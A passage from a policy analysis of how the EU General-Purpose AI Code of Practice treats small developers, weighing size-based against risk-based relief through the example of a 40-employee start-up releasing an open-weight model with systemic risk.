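| Full whistleblowing duties above 50 employees | Informing staff of their protection and not retaliating are examples of a healthy risk culture, at any size |
| Simplified compliance for SMEs "where appropriate" | SMEs and small mid-caps may be exempt from some reporting commitments |
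| Experienced companies aim to share expertise with SMEs | A recital favours sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure |

The possible exemption from reporting is the most important provision for small companies in the safety and security chapter. It appears in a recital, part of the introductory text, that cites Article 56(5), the rule that reporting commitments must reflect size and capacity. The recital does not specify which reports a small company may skip or how it gets the exemption. A cautious SME would have to prepare every report until the AI Office told it otherwise, and would save no work. This is a weak way to carry out a requirement of the Act.

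The chapter also lets SMEs and small mid-caps contact the AI Office for support or resources when they work with outside evaluators. Such help could be worth more to them than a shorter report, because outside evaluation is expensive and depends on contacts that a new company may lack. But the chapter does not commit the AI Office to provide anything.

On copyright, small companies may be worse off under the final code than under the second draft. The second draft's commitment to respect opt-outs expressed outside robots.txt, the usual website file, required only best efforts "proportionate to their size and capacities". Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, reports that the drafters replaced "best efforts" wording in the copyright chapter with unqualified commitments. A recital still links proportionate measures to the provider's size, but a small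 company would have to argue that the recital softens an unconditional commitment.

### Relief by size or by risk

Critics of size-based relief argue that harm depends on the model rather than the size of its developer. A criminal can do as much damage with a model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws whether its developer has forty employees or forty thousand. The small company may even pose more risk, because it has fewer people to test the model and protect the weights.

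The second draft calls detailed risk assessment particularly important when a provider "lacks relevant expertise", but two sentences later in the same recital it promises simplified compliance for SMEs. A new, small company is more likely to lack expertise, so the recital gives it a reason to assess risks in more detail while also allowing it to do less.

One reply is to simplify reports and require them less often without reducing the safety work. For high-risk systems, the Omnibus makes quality management proportionate to the provider's size but requires every provider to keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" needed for compliance. Most of the SME variants in the second draft also take this approach. However, testing probably costs much more than paperwork, so a company that files a shorter form but still has to run the same tests saves little.

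The other reply is to set duties by risk first and adjust for size afterwards. A tiny company with a dangerous model would then have heavier duties than a large company with a weak one. The second draft came close to this in several places, such as the rule on the length of Model Reports. The drafters also considered a tiered system focused on the models with the largest or most severe risks, in case there were many more providers of models with systemic risk than they expected. The main weakness of this approach is that someone has to measure the risk before anyone knows which duties apply.

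### One small developer, two approaches

The start-up from the previous section has 40 employees, a turnover of €2 million and a model trained with 2×10^25 operations. If its training methods were so good that the model was among the best in the world at hacking, and it planned to publish the weights for anyone to download, it would still have the full set of duties, because the Act's relief for open-source models does not apply to models with systemic risk.

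The second draft's rules for SMEs mostly lighten the reporting form. The start-up would name one responsible executive, and would have no whistleblowing requirement and no targets for sharing tools. But it would still have to meet the 75 per cent target for elicitation hours at the highest risk tier (KPI 10.4.1). If ten engineers each work 1,600 hours in a year on its largest project outside safety, the target is 12,000 hours, the full-time work of seven or eight people. A shorter form would not offset this work, which would take almost a fifth of the staff.

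This approach would also wrongly give the start-up a target of zero for exploratory safety research, because it is an SME and because it releases only open models. Exploratory research looks for dangers that nobody thought to test for. A company that serves its model from its own computers can switch it off if such a danger appears, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. An open-weight developer therefore has more reason than others to look for these dangers before release. The normal 10 per cent target would require the equivalent of two full-time posts from the start-up's twenty researchers.

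Some of the regular duties could be lighter for models with public weights. Re-running the top-tier evaluations every six months is less useful for these models because the developer can no longer withdraw them after a bad result. A bad result could still warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model, so a yearly test might be a fair compromise. The second draft's targets did not distinguish between models with public weights and other models.

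If risk came first, the start-up's model would be in the highest tier, the elicitation target would stay at 12,000 hours, and the Model Report would have to be as detailed as a large company's. The target for lower tiers was 33 per cent, or 5,280 hours, so classifying the model one tier down would save the start-up the work of about four engineers. This would give it a strong incentive to underestimate the model's risk, and it might do so unintentionally because it has few evaluators.

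The second draft partly addressed this. Measure 16.1 required qualified outsiders to assess a risk before release if the company lacked the expertise to do so, or could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. The start-up would probably have to bring in outsiders on both grounds. Because it would bear the burden of proof, it could not avoid scrutiny by testing too little.

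The outsiders would have to test the model without its safeguards, because that is the relevant measure of risk for an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to answer dangerous requests. This normally takes far too little computing power to make that person a new provider under the Commission's guidelines, so nobody else would be responsible for assessing the altered version. The second draft's KPI 5.2.1 called for a comparison of each risk with and without safeguards, and it had no lighter version for SMEs.

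Putting risk first suits this case better because it keeps the tests that have to happen before an irreversible release. The start-up's size can then determine how it manages them. Larger companies could lend it their evaluation software, and the AI Office could accept a simple form for the administrative parts of the report. The start-up could also offer the model through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights, which the second draft listed as one way to stage a release. This would take some time and computing power, but the start-up could still stop offering the model if something went wrong.

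Under Measure 16.1, a company that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own tests and explain why in the Model Report. Small companies were more likely to need this exception. Established evaluators may have little time for an unknown start-up, so the exception could leave the developers that most need an outside check without one. The second draft allowed the AI Office to do the assessment itself, which would be more useful to a start-up with a highly capable model than any of the exemptions.
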